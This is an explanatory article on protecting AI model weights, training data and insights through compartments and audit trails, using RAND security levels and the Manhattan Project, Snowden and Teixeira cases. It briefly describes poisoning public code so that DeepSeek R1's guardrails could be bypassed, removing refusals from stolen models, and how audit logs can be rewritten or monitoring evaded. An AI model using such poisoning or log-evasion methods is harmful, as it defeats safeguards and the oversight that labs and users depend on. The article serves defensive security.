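# Compartmentalization and audit trails for AI model weights and training data in labs that work with government agencies

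## What is protected, and what compartments and audit trails do

Compartmentalization means dividing sensitive information into compartments, each open only to people with a specific reason to enter. A compartment includes a set of information, systems and people, with a list controlling access. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who did what to which asset, kept for later review. Military and intelligence organizations have long relied on both.

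Companies that develop advanced AI models now apply compartments and audit trails to their own work. Rivals and foreign intelligence services would gain from a stolen model, and contracts with defence and intelligence agencies also require these measures. The companies must also guard against insiders, meaning people or AI agents who could misuse access the lab granted them.

### Three assets

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A file of a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Anyone with the file, enough hardware and the model's architecture (the layout into which the numbers fit) can run the model, and a thief can sometimes infer the architecture from the weights. Stolen weights are valuable because the thief pays only to run the model, not to train it. The research organization RAND (2024), in a report on weight theft, cited $78 million as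 the reported cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and estimated that running a large language model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word).

*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with that RAND report's first author. Nevo worries most that a stolen model will be misused. The thief runs it on other machines, so the lab can't monitor what users ask, and the thief can train away the refusals the lab built in.

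Weights are fairly convenient to defend because they form one discrete object, and most of the staff who use a model never need to read the file. A lab can put the file behind an interface that returns the model's answers without exposing the weights.

Training data is also large (GPT-4's was rumoured to exceed ten terabytes), but it moves through pipelines that collect, clean, filter and mix it, and each stage can leave copies behind. Much of it was never secret, since labs scrape public sources and buy from commercial aggregators who can sell the same text to others. Theft therefore matters mainly for the data that nobody else has.

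An attacker may also want to change training data rather than steal it. *AI Integrity*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 case in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 then trained on that text, and users could afterwards bypass its safety guardrails. If the account is right, restricting who could read DeepSeek's training data would not have prevented this, because the attacker never had to enter DeepSeek's systems.

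Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make training or running a model better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), sorts them into ways to design and train a model, improve it after the main training run, and run it faster or get more out of it. These insights add up quickly, and from 2012 to 2023 the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year.

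Unlike stolen weights, which give the thief one model, a stolen insight can improve every model the thief later trains, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. An insight may be a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code or a trick that takes a few sentences to explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their expert workshop said that even something like the transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

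An insight also tends to exist in several places. The same training recipe is in source code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it, so locking the code protects only one of the three. The assets overlap too. Someone who steals the weights can work out some of the methods behind them, and a new way of cleaning data counts as an insight even though the raw dataset does not.

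RAND uses separate security scales for weights (SL1 to SL5) and insights (ISL1 to ISL5). Each runs from defences that stop amateurs to defences that might stop a leading state's priority operations.

### How a compartment works

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an invented company to explain compartments. Its training team has found a recipe that reaches a given level of capability with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data because her team is deciding which data to prioritize.

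Without compartments, she asks a colleague on Slack. He pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. An attacker who takes over any of their accounts now has the recipe, and nobody can say afterwards how many copies exist.

To set up compartments, the lab first labels its assets with codewords. The training team's material gets ALPINE and the data team's gets SUMMIT. The codewords are deliberately unrelated to the material, so an outsider who sees one on a folder learns nothing about the contents.

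Next, the lab assigns each compartment an owner and an authorization list of who may enter. Everyone on the list signs a non-disclosure agreement that names the codeword and its handling rules.

Software then enforces the list. When someone tries to open an ALPINE file, the access system checks their identity and refuses unless they are on the list. Without this step, the compartment depends on every manager's discipline every day. It may still help, because an attacker who takes over Dr. Chen's account gets only what colleagues chose to share with her.

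The last step is a procedure for moving material across the boundary, since people do have legitimate reasons to request it. Dr. Chen never opens an ALPINE file. Instead, the ALPINE owner approves a transfer, and a researcher inside the compartment writes a summary of how efficiency varies with the data mix, leaving out the techniques. The summary travels through a logged channel, and the monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has gone from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. A spy who fully controls the data team's machines would get only this summary from ALPINE.

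Under this arrangement, Dr. Chen waits longer and gets an answer only to the question she asked. If she had seen the recipe, she might have asked a different one. This is a real drawback for research, where people often don't know in advance what they need.

A lab can add two more controls at the outer edge of its network. An egress limit caps how much data can leave in a given time. Data loss prevention (DLP) software flags or blocks sensitive files on their way out. Both protect a multi-terabyte weight file much better than an idea that fits in an email.

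Even a lab that trusts its staff has reason to limit how many people can read the weights. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo supposed that 50 employees can read them and that the chief executive is 98% sure of each one. If the employees' decisions are independent, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). With ten employees, it is 18%. The 98% is a guess, and the decisions may not be independent, since someone who bribes one team member may well try the next. But the conclusion that a shorter list lowers the risk doesn't depend on either assumption.

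### Need-to-know and three rules that resemble it

Security staff use several terms in this area almost interchangeably, though each concerns a different question. An engineer whose job is to make a model respond faster can serve as an example for all of them.

Need-to-know is the rule that access depends on a person's task, not on rank, clearance or employment. An employee with a task in a compartment may enter it, but her vice-president, who has no task there, may not.

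Least privilege limits what she can do once inside. She has to run the model and measure its speed, so she gets permission to do that but not to copy the weight file. *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 Controls*, a summary of the US standards institute's security catalogue, extends the rule to software processes that act on a user's behalf.

Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive job so that no one person can complete it alone. If one person can request an export of the weights, someone else must have the power to grant it. The most familiar form is two-party authorization, in which a sensitive action goes ahead only when a second authorized person approves it. Nevo's arithmetic can be extended to leaks that require two dishonest people. The chance that a list of 50 people contains at least two is about 26%, and for a list of ten it is under 2%. Those two would still have to find each other.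 The calculation leaves out the weak point, which is that an honest approver may approve a request without checking it.

Ordinary access control is discretionary, meaning that a person with access to a file can pass that access on, as Dr. Chen's colleague did on Slack. With mandatory access control, the system compares a label on the file with the user's formal authorization, and no user can waive the result. Each label combines a rank, such as Secret, with a set of categories, such as {ALPINE}. One label dominates another if its rank is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's.

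The Bell-LaPadula model lets a user read a file only if the user's label dominates the file's, and write to a file only if the file's label dominates the user's. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) laid the mathematical groundwork for the model.

Under the reading rule, someone with Secret and {SUMMIT} cannot open a file marked Secret and {ALPINE}, even though both are Secret. The writing rule would have stopped the Slack message. A company-wide channel carries no categories, so its label doesn't dominate that of an ALPINE researcher working on ALPINE material, and the system blocks the paste even though the researcher is allowed to read the recipe. Applied strictly, the writing rule also blocks the harmless summary, because neither ALPINE nor SUMMIT dominates the other and nothing may flow between them in either direction. Someone therefore has to approve every useful transfer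 as an exception, and a lab has good reason to log these exceptions with particular care.

The "Orange Book", a US Department of Defense standard (1985), required trusted systems to enforce explicit access rules and to keep protected audit records that let an investigator trace security-relevant actions to the person responsible.

Under the same standard, putting classified data on a computer product required accreditation, even if the product had a good rating. Accreditation is a government official's formal decision that a particular system or facility may handle data of a given sensitivity. The distinction between rating and accreditation still matters to companies with government customers.

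### What an audit trail holds

For example, an audit record might state that user 4471 copied the file recipe-v9 from the ALPINE store to workstation 88 at 02:14:07 on 4 March, and that the copy succeeded. This record contains the six things required by *AU-3 Content of Audit Records*, a control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*: the type of event, when it happened, where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or objects involved. Refused attempts need a record as much as successful ones, since a run of refusals is often the first sign that someone is testing what they can access.

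Audit requirements cover much more than the record format. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, lists 56 audit controls and control enhancements in *Audit and Accountability (AU)*. The clearest explanation of the reasoning behind such rules is still the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987).

The guide starts from the need for an auditor to be able to pull up everything one person did and everyone who touched one file. A lab needs to search by person when it investigates a suspect, and by file when it finds its recipe in a competitor's product and has no suspect yet.

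The guide requires that only audit personnel can read the trail and that unauthorized users can neither change it nor switch it off. It treats the trail as being as sensitive as the most sensitive data on the system. The invented record shows why, since it reveals that ALPINE exists, the name of a file and the number of someone who can open it. A central log of all compartments would reveal that each of them exists. Under the guide, the system should generally discard unrecognized usernames, because people sometimes type their password into the username box by mistake and the log would then record it.

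The auditor reads the trail, and in small systems the auditor is often also the system administrator. This is awkward because administrators have the widest access. The guide recommends that administrators who choose which events to record should not be able to exempt themselves. At the higher Orange Book classes, the act of taking on the security administrator's role must also be auditable.

Someone also has to decide how much to record. If the system stores only events that an administrator selected in advance, it runs faster and the log stays readable, but nobody can predict which events will matter. Suppose a lab records every copy of a weight file but no reads of internal documents, and a departing researcher spends his last week reading those documents. The lab cannot collect the missing records afterward. Storing everything and filtering later avoids this problem but produces a very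 large log that someone has to search.

### How a hash chain exposes an edited log

A person who can copy a weight file may also be able to edit the record of the copying. A tamper-evident log is one that anybody who changes or deletes an entry leaves with a detectable trace. The usual building block is a hash function, H, which turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length. The log stores such a value next to each entry and computes it from the new entry together with the previous value:

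h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, h_i is the value beside it, and the two bars mean "written one after the other". Each value therefore depends on every entry before it.

A reader can check a toy version with a pocket calculator. Each entry is the number of gigabytes a user copied, written in three digits. H is the two-digit remainder when the two numbers, written side by side, are divided by 97. The starting value is h_0 = 00, and the three true entries are 007, 850 and 012.

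- For the first entry, 00 and 007 make 7, and the remainder is 07.
- For the second, 07 and 850 make 7,850, and the remainder is 90.
- For the third, 90 and 012 make 90,012, and the remainder is 93.

Now the user who copied 850 gigabytes changes that entry to 005.

| Entry | True record | Stored value | Record after the edit | Value on recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 007 | 07 | 007 | 07 |
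| 2 | 850 | 90 | 005 | 21 |
| 3 | 012 | 93 | 012 | 60 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 21 at the second entry, where the log has 90. If the user also replaces the stored 90 with 21, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the auditor gets 60 and the log has 93.

The toy function makes it easy to find another entry with the same value. If the user had written 074 instead of 850, the remainder would still have been 90 and the auditor would not have noticed the change. Cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256 are built to avoid this flaw, and no known computer could find a second entry that yields the same value.

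Even with a perfect hash, the user could rewrite the whole chain, putting 21 and 60 beside the later entries, and the result would be consistent. The user could also delete the last entry and its value, and the remaining chain would still check out. An auditor can detect either change only with a copy of the latest value, 93, from a place the user cannot reach. The lab therefore has to send the latest value elsewhere at regular intervals, for instance to a machine run by different administrators. If it does so once a day, the user can still rewrite up to a day's entries.

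The chain also can't reveal events that the system never logged, and it doesn't guarantee that entries are accurate. If someone used a colleague's password, the log will preserve the colleague's name.

### Preventing, deterring, detecting, reconstructing

A security measure can prevent theft, deter it, detect it, or help reconstruct it, and arguments about whether a measure worked go wrong when people confuse these functions. Suppose someone wants to copy a weight file. Prevention means the attempt fails. Deterrence means the person never tries, for fear of being caught. Detection means someone learns of the copying in time to stop it or limit the damage. Reconstruction means investigators can establish afterwards what was taken, when, and through whose account.

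A log entry can help detect a theft or reconstruct it later, depending only on when somebody reads it. An analyst who reads the entry within five minutes may be able to save the file, but after five months the file is gone, and the entry may only help in court.

Deterrence is the hardest benefit to demonstrate, because a theft that nobody attempted leaves no trace. According to the National Computer Security Center, an audit deters would-be violators only if they know that it exists and that someone actively uses it.

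| Measure | Preventing | Deterring | Detecting | Reconstructing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartment with software enforcement | Yes, against everyone off the list | Slightly | If refusals raise an alert | Shortens the list of suspects |
| Two-party authorization | Yes, unless both people collude or one approves blindly | Yes | The second person may object | Puts two names on each action |
| Egress limit | Slows bulk copying | Slightly | Gives staff more time to notice | No |
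| Data loss prevention | Blocks files it recognizes | If staff know of it | Flags files it recognizes | Partly, through its alerts |
| Audit trail | No | If staff know of it | If someone reads it in time | Yes, for recorded events |
| Hash chain on the log | No | Against editing the log | Exposes edited entries | Makes the record more credible |

The "no" for audit trails under preventing needs a small qualification. The Orange Book required systems in its upper classes to count suspicious events, alert the administrator at once when the count passed a threshold, and end the activity if it continued, for example by locking the user's terminal. This prevents the rest of a theft, but it depends on an automatic rule that acts on the records. A lab that keeps the records without such a rule, or without anyone to answer the alert, can only use them to reconstruct what happened.

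Compartments are good at keeping out people who aren't on the access list, but nearly useless against someone on the list who misuses access the job requires. They still limit the loss, since a dishonest researcher with access only to ALPINE can take ALPINE material but not SUMMIT material.

The table applies best to weights, because every theft of weights has to pass through a machine that could block or record it. It applies less well to training data, which exists in many copies, and worst to insights. If a researcher reads the recipe with authorization and later explains it to a competitor over dinner, the only log entry is for the authorized reading, which looks like normal work.

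## What earlier secret programmes learned: the Manhattan Project, Snowden and Teixeira

Investigators have often published accounts of how governments' compartments and audit trails failed. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, relied mostly on compartments. Edward Snowden took documents from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2012 and 2013, and Jack Teixeira leaked classified information from an Air National Guard base in 2022 and 2023. Both men used networks that had compartments and also kept logs, so their cases show how both measures worked in practice.

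### Groves's rule and the exception at Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. Under his version of need-to-know, each member was to understand his own part of the effort thoroughly, "that, and nothing more". Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), a blog post about Groves's memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, takes its title from this rule.

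According to the Nuclear Museum in Albuquerque, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. His intelligence and counterintelligence staff kept separate records and reported directly to him.

Senior officials were not automatically told about the Manhattan Project. In a 1965 interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves said that, as far as he knew, Harry Truman had known nothing about it until he became President, after nearly three months as Vice-President.

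Groves kept things from his own superiors too. In Manhattan Project Voices' *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, he said he would not have told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, anything about what really counted. At the time, the project could not make a working barrier, the porous membrane that one method of enriching uranium depended on, and Groves saw no reason to report this. He also thought nobody in Stimson's position should have given him so much freedom. The arrangement worked out, but shutting superiors out of a compartment also keeps them from learning that the work is in trouble.

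The rule met most resistance at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that the scientists needed weekly colloquia and other exchanges to solve difficult problems. Groves reluctantly accepted this. Scientific staff wore white badges, which admitted them to the colloquia, while technicians and machinists had narrower access. With few barriers inside the laboratory, the Army concentrated on isolating it as a whole, through a remote site, censored mail and tight limits on contact with the project's other laboratories.

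The physicist Edward Condon, the laboratory's associate director, resigned over the quarrel in spring 1943, only weeks after arriving. Groves had reprimanded Oppenheimer for discussing technical matters with the head of the Chicago laboratory. Condon wrote to Oppenheimer that the security policy left him working "with three hands tied behind your back". Groves, by contrast, argued in his memoir that compartments made the project more efficient because people stuck to their own jobs.

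### What Fuchs and Hall passed on

At least two physicists at Los Alamos gave secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of the British team, worked on the theory of implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. Theodore Hall, an American who arrived at age 18, worked on experiments that measured how well the explosives compressed the plutonium.

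Hall approached Soviet intelligence in New York in October 1944 and passed on information about the laboratory and implosion. In June 1945 Fuchs handed his courier in Santa Fe a description of the plutonium bomb, with a sketch and dimensions. The two men did not know about each other, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design.

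Both men had clearance and were assigned to the work, so no access list would have kept them out. The colloquia may have added to what they knew, but much of what Fuchs passed on came from his own calculations, which ending the colloquia would not have protected.

The project's own security staff did not catch them. American codebreakers working through old Soviet cables identified Fuchs in 1949, more than three years after he had left Los Alamos. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but he admitted nothing and prosecutors never charged him.

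### Did the compartments slow the work, and did they limit the losses?

Goldberg (1995) observes in *Groves and the Scientists* that historians celebrate the Los Alamos scientists' collective performance in designing and making the weapons almost from scratch in less than three years. That speed fits Oppenheimer's view that open discussion was essential, but doesn't prove it. The laboratory also had enormous funds, many of the best physicists alive and a war to win, and there was no similar laboratory with internal compartments to compare it with.

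*Los Alamos from Below*, a 1975 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, offers the nearest thing to a comparison of the same team's work before and after learning its purpose. A group of young Army technicians ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to tell them they were helping to build a bomb. They began working nights and inventing better methods, and finished nine problems in the next three months, about nine times the earlier rate. Feynman was recalling this thirty years later. He had also taken over the group around the time they were told, so some of the gain may have come from better management.

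The same lecture describes how withholding information from one site created a danger. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched the uranium, the Army knew roughly how much material a bomb needed and planned to keep less than that in the plant. Nobody there knew that in water a far smaller amount can start a chain reaction. Emilio Segrè, a visitor from Los Alamos, saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution and learned that they meant to handle the enriched material the same way. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the physics, with instructions to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there were told.

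Fuchs's case is some of the best evidence that compartments limited the losses. Before moving to Los Alamos in August 1944, he worked on uranium enrichment in New York, and what he gave his courier there was mainly about enrichment. He could pass on details of the plutonium bomb only after the transfer. David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos who also spied for the Soviet Union, made parts for the explosive system and had no white badge. Two scientists who had worked on the bomb later swore that his sketch of it was crude and contained errors. However, Greenglass had little scientific training and might have drawn a poor sketch even if he had attended the colloquia.

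The evidence partly supports both claims. Compartmentalization hindered work most among people working on the same problem, which is where Groves relented. Between sites, it did keep spies from taking more than they could access in their own jobs, but at Los Alamos one spy's access included the design of the bomb.

### Executive Order 13587 and the insider-threat programmes

One person can copy far more from a computer network than Fuchs could carry. In 2010 an Army intelligence analyst, Chelsea (then Bradley) Manning, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents. President Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, on the security of classified computer networks.

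The order required every agency that used classified networks to name a senior official responsible for them, assess its own compliance and run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. A task force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote the minimum standards, issued in November 2012. Agencies had to monitor what users did on those networks, train staff to report warning signs, and give analysts combined security, personnel and counterintelligence information, so that someone would see the whole pattern when each colleague had seen only one odd incident.

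The order also made the NSA's director and the Secretary of Defense jointly responsible for technical safeguards on classified networks across the government. Snowden had been copying files from the NSA's networks for four months when the minimum standards came out.

### How an administrator crossed the compartments

The fullest official account of what Snowden did, the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor Edward Snowden* (2016), is hostile to him. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) shows that Snowden and other critics reject its conclusions. The committee's staff did not interview him or his co-workers, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. The review's account of his character and motives therefore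 deserves more caution than its account of the network.

Snowden was a systems administrator at the NSA's site in Hawaii, working for the contractor Dell. Part of his job was to move large numbers of files between servers. In July 2012 he began collecting documents with two download tools that administrators used for legitimate work. Where internal web pages had numbered addresses, he wrote a short script to fetch them all. For this first stage, he seems to have needed little more than a normal account, because so much of the material was on pages that other cleared users could also open.

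He then used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' personal network drives. Someone who maintains a storage system usually needs permissions across all of it. In the invented lab of the previous section, the person who maintains both the ALPINE and the SUMMIT servers could read both without being on either authorization list. Snowden also persuaded several co-workers to give him their security credentials so he could reach files that even his own account could not open. One of these co-workers later lost his clearance and resigned.

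Snowden's copying did not trigger the NSA's alerts for abnormal network traffic, because moving large amounts of data was his job. Another administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive was unusually full and asked why. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties, and apparently no one pursued the matter.

### What the logs could establish

Snowden also had to get the documents out of the building. He knew that the NSA logged everything users did on its standard desktop computers. In August 2012 he asked for a hybrid machine, a desktop computer that staff used only to reach a virtual computer on a server. Many people at the site had one, so he needed no special approval. According to the House Intelligence Committee, the set-up had a loophole, and there is no evidence that the NSA knew about it.

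In March 2013 Snowden took a job with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, which gave him access to more documents but no hybrid machine. He drove twenty minutes back to his old desk after hours to remove files, and nobody stopped him even though he had no work reason to be there.

The NSA learned of the theft too late to act on it. Snowden told his supervisor he needed medical leave, then flew to Hong Kong in May. Booz Allen started looking for him on 3 June and reported him to NSA security on 5 June, the day *The Guardian* published the first story.

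Investigators could then use the records to work out how Snowden had done it. They estimated that he removed about 1.5 million documents, excluding another 374,000 that were blank. But Keith Alexander, who had just retired as NSA director, told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2014 that the agency could count only what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded, and had no accurate way of counting what he took.

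The figure of 1.5 million documents is better read as an estimate of exposure than as an inventory. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 of them, less than a tenth of one per cent. The logs couldn't show who had copies, so the Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million as though an adversary might have them, while the intelligence agencies assessed only a small part.

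### Late repairs

The House Intelligence Committee concluded that fairly simple measures would have stopped Snowden or sharply reduced what he could take. The NSA could have detected the misuse of download tools automatically and disabled removable media on the computers of staff who didn't need it. It could also have required a second person for every transfer to removable media. The committee directed the NSA to adopt a two-person rule for its most privileged administrators and some of those one tier below.

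After the Snowden leak, the NSA planned 40 fixes under the name "Secure the Net" and by June 2015 had reported 34 complete. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven that dealt with privileged accounts.

| Repair | What the inspector general found |
|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Done |
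| Count the administrators | Done |
| Two-person access to data centres | Partly done, with unlocked server racks at three of the four sites visited |
| Two-stage login checks for administrators | Partly done, and missing for some high-risk users |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effectively done |
| Fewer privileged users | Not done |
| Fewer people authorized to move data on removable media | Not done |

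Before the Snowden leak, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access, because it had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet that it could no longer produce. Its list of people who could move data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the agency made at least a large part of both groups reapply and reported the repairs complete, after which both groups grew.

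The NSA's managers replied that they had acted quickly because the risk was urgent, and that no measure can remove insider risk entirely. The second point is true, but it doesn't explain why the agency reported unfinished work as finished.

The two-person rules took even longer to implement. Five years after the leak, Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that the NSA's inspector general had found them improperly implemented at data centres and equipment rooms. Defense One (2019) reported the same weakness. These rules covered entry to rooms, but Snowden had worked from a desk, so the rule requiring a second person for transfers to removable media would have mattered more against him.

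### Teixeira and the warnings that stayed in the unit

Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who kept computer networks running for the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. His job required a Top Secret clearance and an account on the intelligence agencies' shared top-secret network, and the account let him open intelligence reports from around the world. In 2022 he began posting secrets to friends on Discord, a chat platform popular with video-game players, first as typed text and later as photographs of printed documents.

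Unlike Snowden, he attracted suspicion repeatedly. Court filings describe three occasions:

- In September 2022 a colleague saw him take notes on classified intelligence and put the paper in his pocket.
- In October, after he had asked unusually specific questions at a briefing, supervisors ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence.
- In January 2023 a sergeant saw him reading intelligence again.

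Teixeira kept his access throughout. The Air Force Inspector General's report, published in December 2023, found that members of his unit knew of as many as four suspicious incidents. A few understood the overall pattern but deliberately did not report all of it, partly because they feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general judged that a full report from any of them would probably have led to restrictions on Teixeira's access and shortened the leak by several months. The warnings reached people who could tell him to stop, but not the people who decided whether he should keep his account.

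Insider-threat programmes were supposed to prevent this failure, which came eleven years after the executive order. They depend on colleagues to report what they see, and the few people who saw the most of Teixeira's behaviour withheld some of what they knew.

The physical controls were weak as well. Night crews were small, sometimes with one person working alone for hours, and nobody monitored what they printed.

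The network kept records, which prosecutors later used to show that Teixeira had opened hundreds of documents unrelated to his job since February 2022 and had searched for terms such as "Ruby Ridge", the site of a 1992 siege in Idaho. An FBI affidavit cited the logs to show that he had opened one document about a day before its contents appeared on Discord. Nobody seems to have acted on these records while he was posting. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the documents had spread across the internet, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

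The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and relieved the commander of Teixeira's wing, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel* (2023). The Guard also took the wing's intelligence group off its mission.

One mistake by commanders in Teixeira's unit was to encourage computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The Air Force Inspector General found that the briefings gave them more classified detail than they needed for this, and made it harder for anyone to question why a network technician was reading intelligence. Feynman's technicians also had to know that they were helping to build a bomb, but they could do their calculations without knowing its full design. Teixeira could likewise have learned what his network was for, and kept it running,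 without seeing that week's intelligence.

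## Designs for AI labs: RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

The NSA repaired its controls after Snowden had taken the documents, but AI labs can still plan before a theft on that scale. Three published designs describe what the labs would have to build. The first is RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, and the other two extend it.

The 2024 team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They used the interviews and public sources to compile 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get at the weights, from a phishing email to a military takeover of the site. The team included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that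 had never become public.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions and apply them unchanged to insights.

| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
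| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

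Each security level is meant to stop the attacker class with the same number, but the assurance is weaker at higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers. An SL4 system can likely thwart most OC4 operations, but the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 of these a year. An SL5 system could plausibly stop most OC5 operations, so a lab that reached SL5 could still lose its weights to one of them.

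Snowden and Teixeira had no team and little money, but they belong in OC3 because stopping an insider takes a lab about as much investment as stopping a criminal syndicate. Fuchs is harder to place, since he had both an insider's access and the backing of a state intelligence service. A lab that has prepared for disgruntled employees may not be able to stop one who is instructed and paid by a foreign service.

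Much of the protection for weights comes from limiting how many copies exist and how many people can read them. At SL2, the lab stores weights only on servers, never on laptops or other local devices, which prevents entire types of attack through employees' machines. SL3 adds the copy-resistant interfaces described earlier. The lab has to consider these interfaces separately for training, research, internal use, public access and any copy installed at a customer's site.

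### Insights need more than a locked server

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their extension of the scheme in July 2026. All 38 ways of stealing weights carry over to insights, and they added six more:

- drawing secrets out of someone in conversation
- exploiting former employees
- looking over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
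- poisoning training data so that a model gathers up insights for the thief

A camera pointed at a whiteboard can't carry off two terabytes of weights, but it can photograph a recipe.

The experts consulted thought that even OC1 amateurs could use some of the 44 vectors. These included exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, staff tricked into helping, and tampered open-source software. Such attacks mostly succeed because the defender has made a mistake, so expensive security does little good if a password is in a public code repository. Workshop participants worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference.

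The insight levels, ISL1 to ISL5, are cumulative, and each one assumes that the lab has also taken the corresponding measures for weights. A lab may still choose different levels for the two, for example SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights, if it thinks attackers mainly want the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a lab would probably need to protect a given insight from a given class of attacker, but they don't say which insights deserve protection.

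### Dr. Chen's request at every level

Compartments start at ISL2 and get stricter at higher levels. At each level, Dr. Chen of the data team (SUMMIT) asks how the efficiency of the training team's recipe (ALPINE) depends on the mix of training data.

| Level | How she gets her answer | What a thief with her account gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | A colleague pastes the recipe into a shared channel | The whole recipe |
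| ISL1 | She opens the training team's repository and reads the recipe | The recipe and every other team's insights |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the training team's lead, who sends a summary | The data team's material and the summary |
| ISL3 | The ALPINE owner approves a summary, which goes through a logged channel | The same, but unusual requests for more raise an alert |
| ISL4 | Two ALPINE staff approve a marked copy, which a secure transfer system re-encrypts for SUMMIT | The same, in a copy that investigators can trace to her |
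| ISL5 | An administrative office forwards her request, and staff carry the summary across on a removable drive | The same, but only from inside the facility, and with no network route to ALPINE |

ISL2, one of the cheapest steps, makes the biggest difference to this thief. From ISL2 up, the thief can get much the same material through Dr. Chen's account. The higher levels matter when a colleague is careless or the attacker controls more than one account.

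At ISL2, the recipe stays inside the training team only because the team's lead chooses to send a summary, and a busy lead might attach the whole document instead. At ISL3, the ALPINE owner still decides what may cross the compartment's boundary, but software keeps out anyone not on the authorization list and logs each transfer. Labels on sensitive files also specify which programs may open them and where the system may save copies, so it can block, for instance, syncing an ALPINE file to a personal cloud account.

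ISL3 also limits administrators, who received so little scrutiny at the NSA. They get elevated rights for a particular task, the rights expire after a short period, and the system records each use. Monitoring software builds a profile of each account's normal activity and flags departures from it. This might have caught Teixeira when he began reading intelligence unrelated to his job. Snowden would have been harder to detect because his normal work was moving large numbers of files.

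At ISL3, an attacker who takes over servers shared by several compartments may still be able to move between those compartments. ISL4 prevents this by encrypting each compartment with its own keys, if possible under separate key-management systems. Someone who controls every SUMMIT server then learns nothing about ALPINE, and an administrator who manages storage for both compartments sees only encrypted data unless he also holds the keys.

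Another ISL4 measure is file tainting, in which the core of the operating system tracks where sensitive information goes. When Dr. Chen writes a planning document that draws on the ALPINE summary, the system marks her document too and blocks attempts to save it to an unapproved place, unless someone grants an exemption, which is logged. Tainting tracks data only within a computer, so it would not have tracked the secrets that Teixeira typed out by hand or, later, photographed on printouts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore also recommend banning personal devices from secure areas and searching people as they leave.

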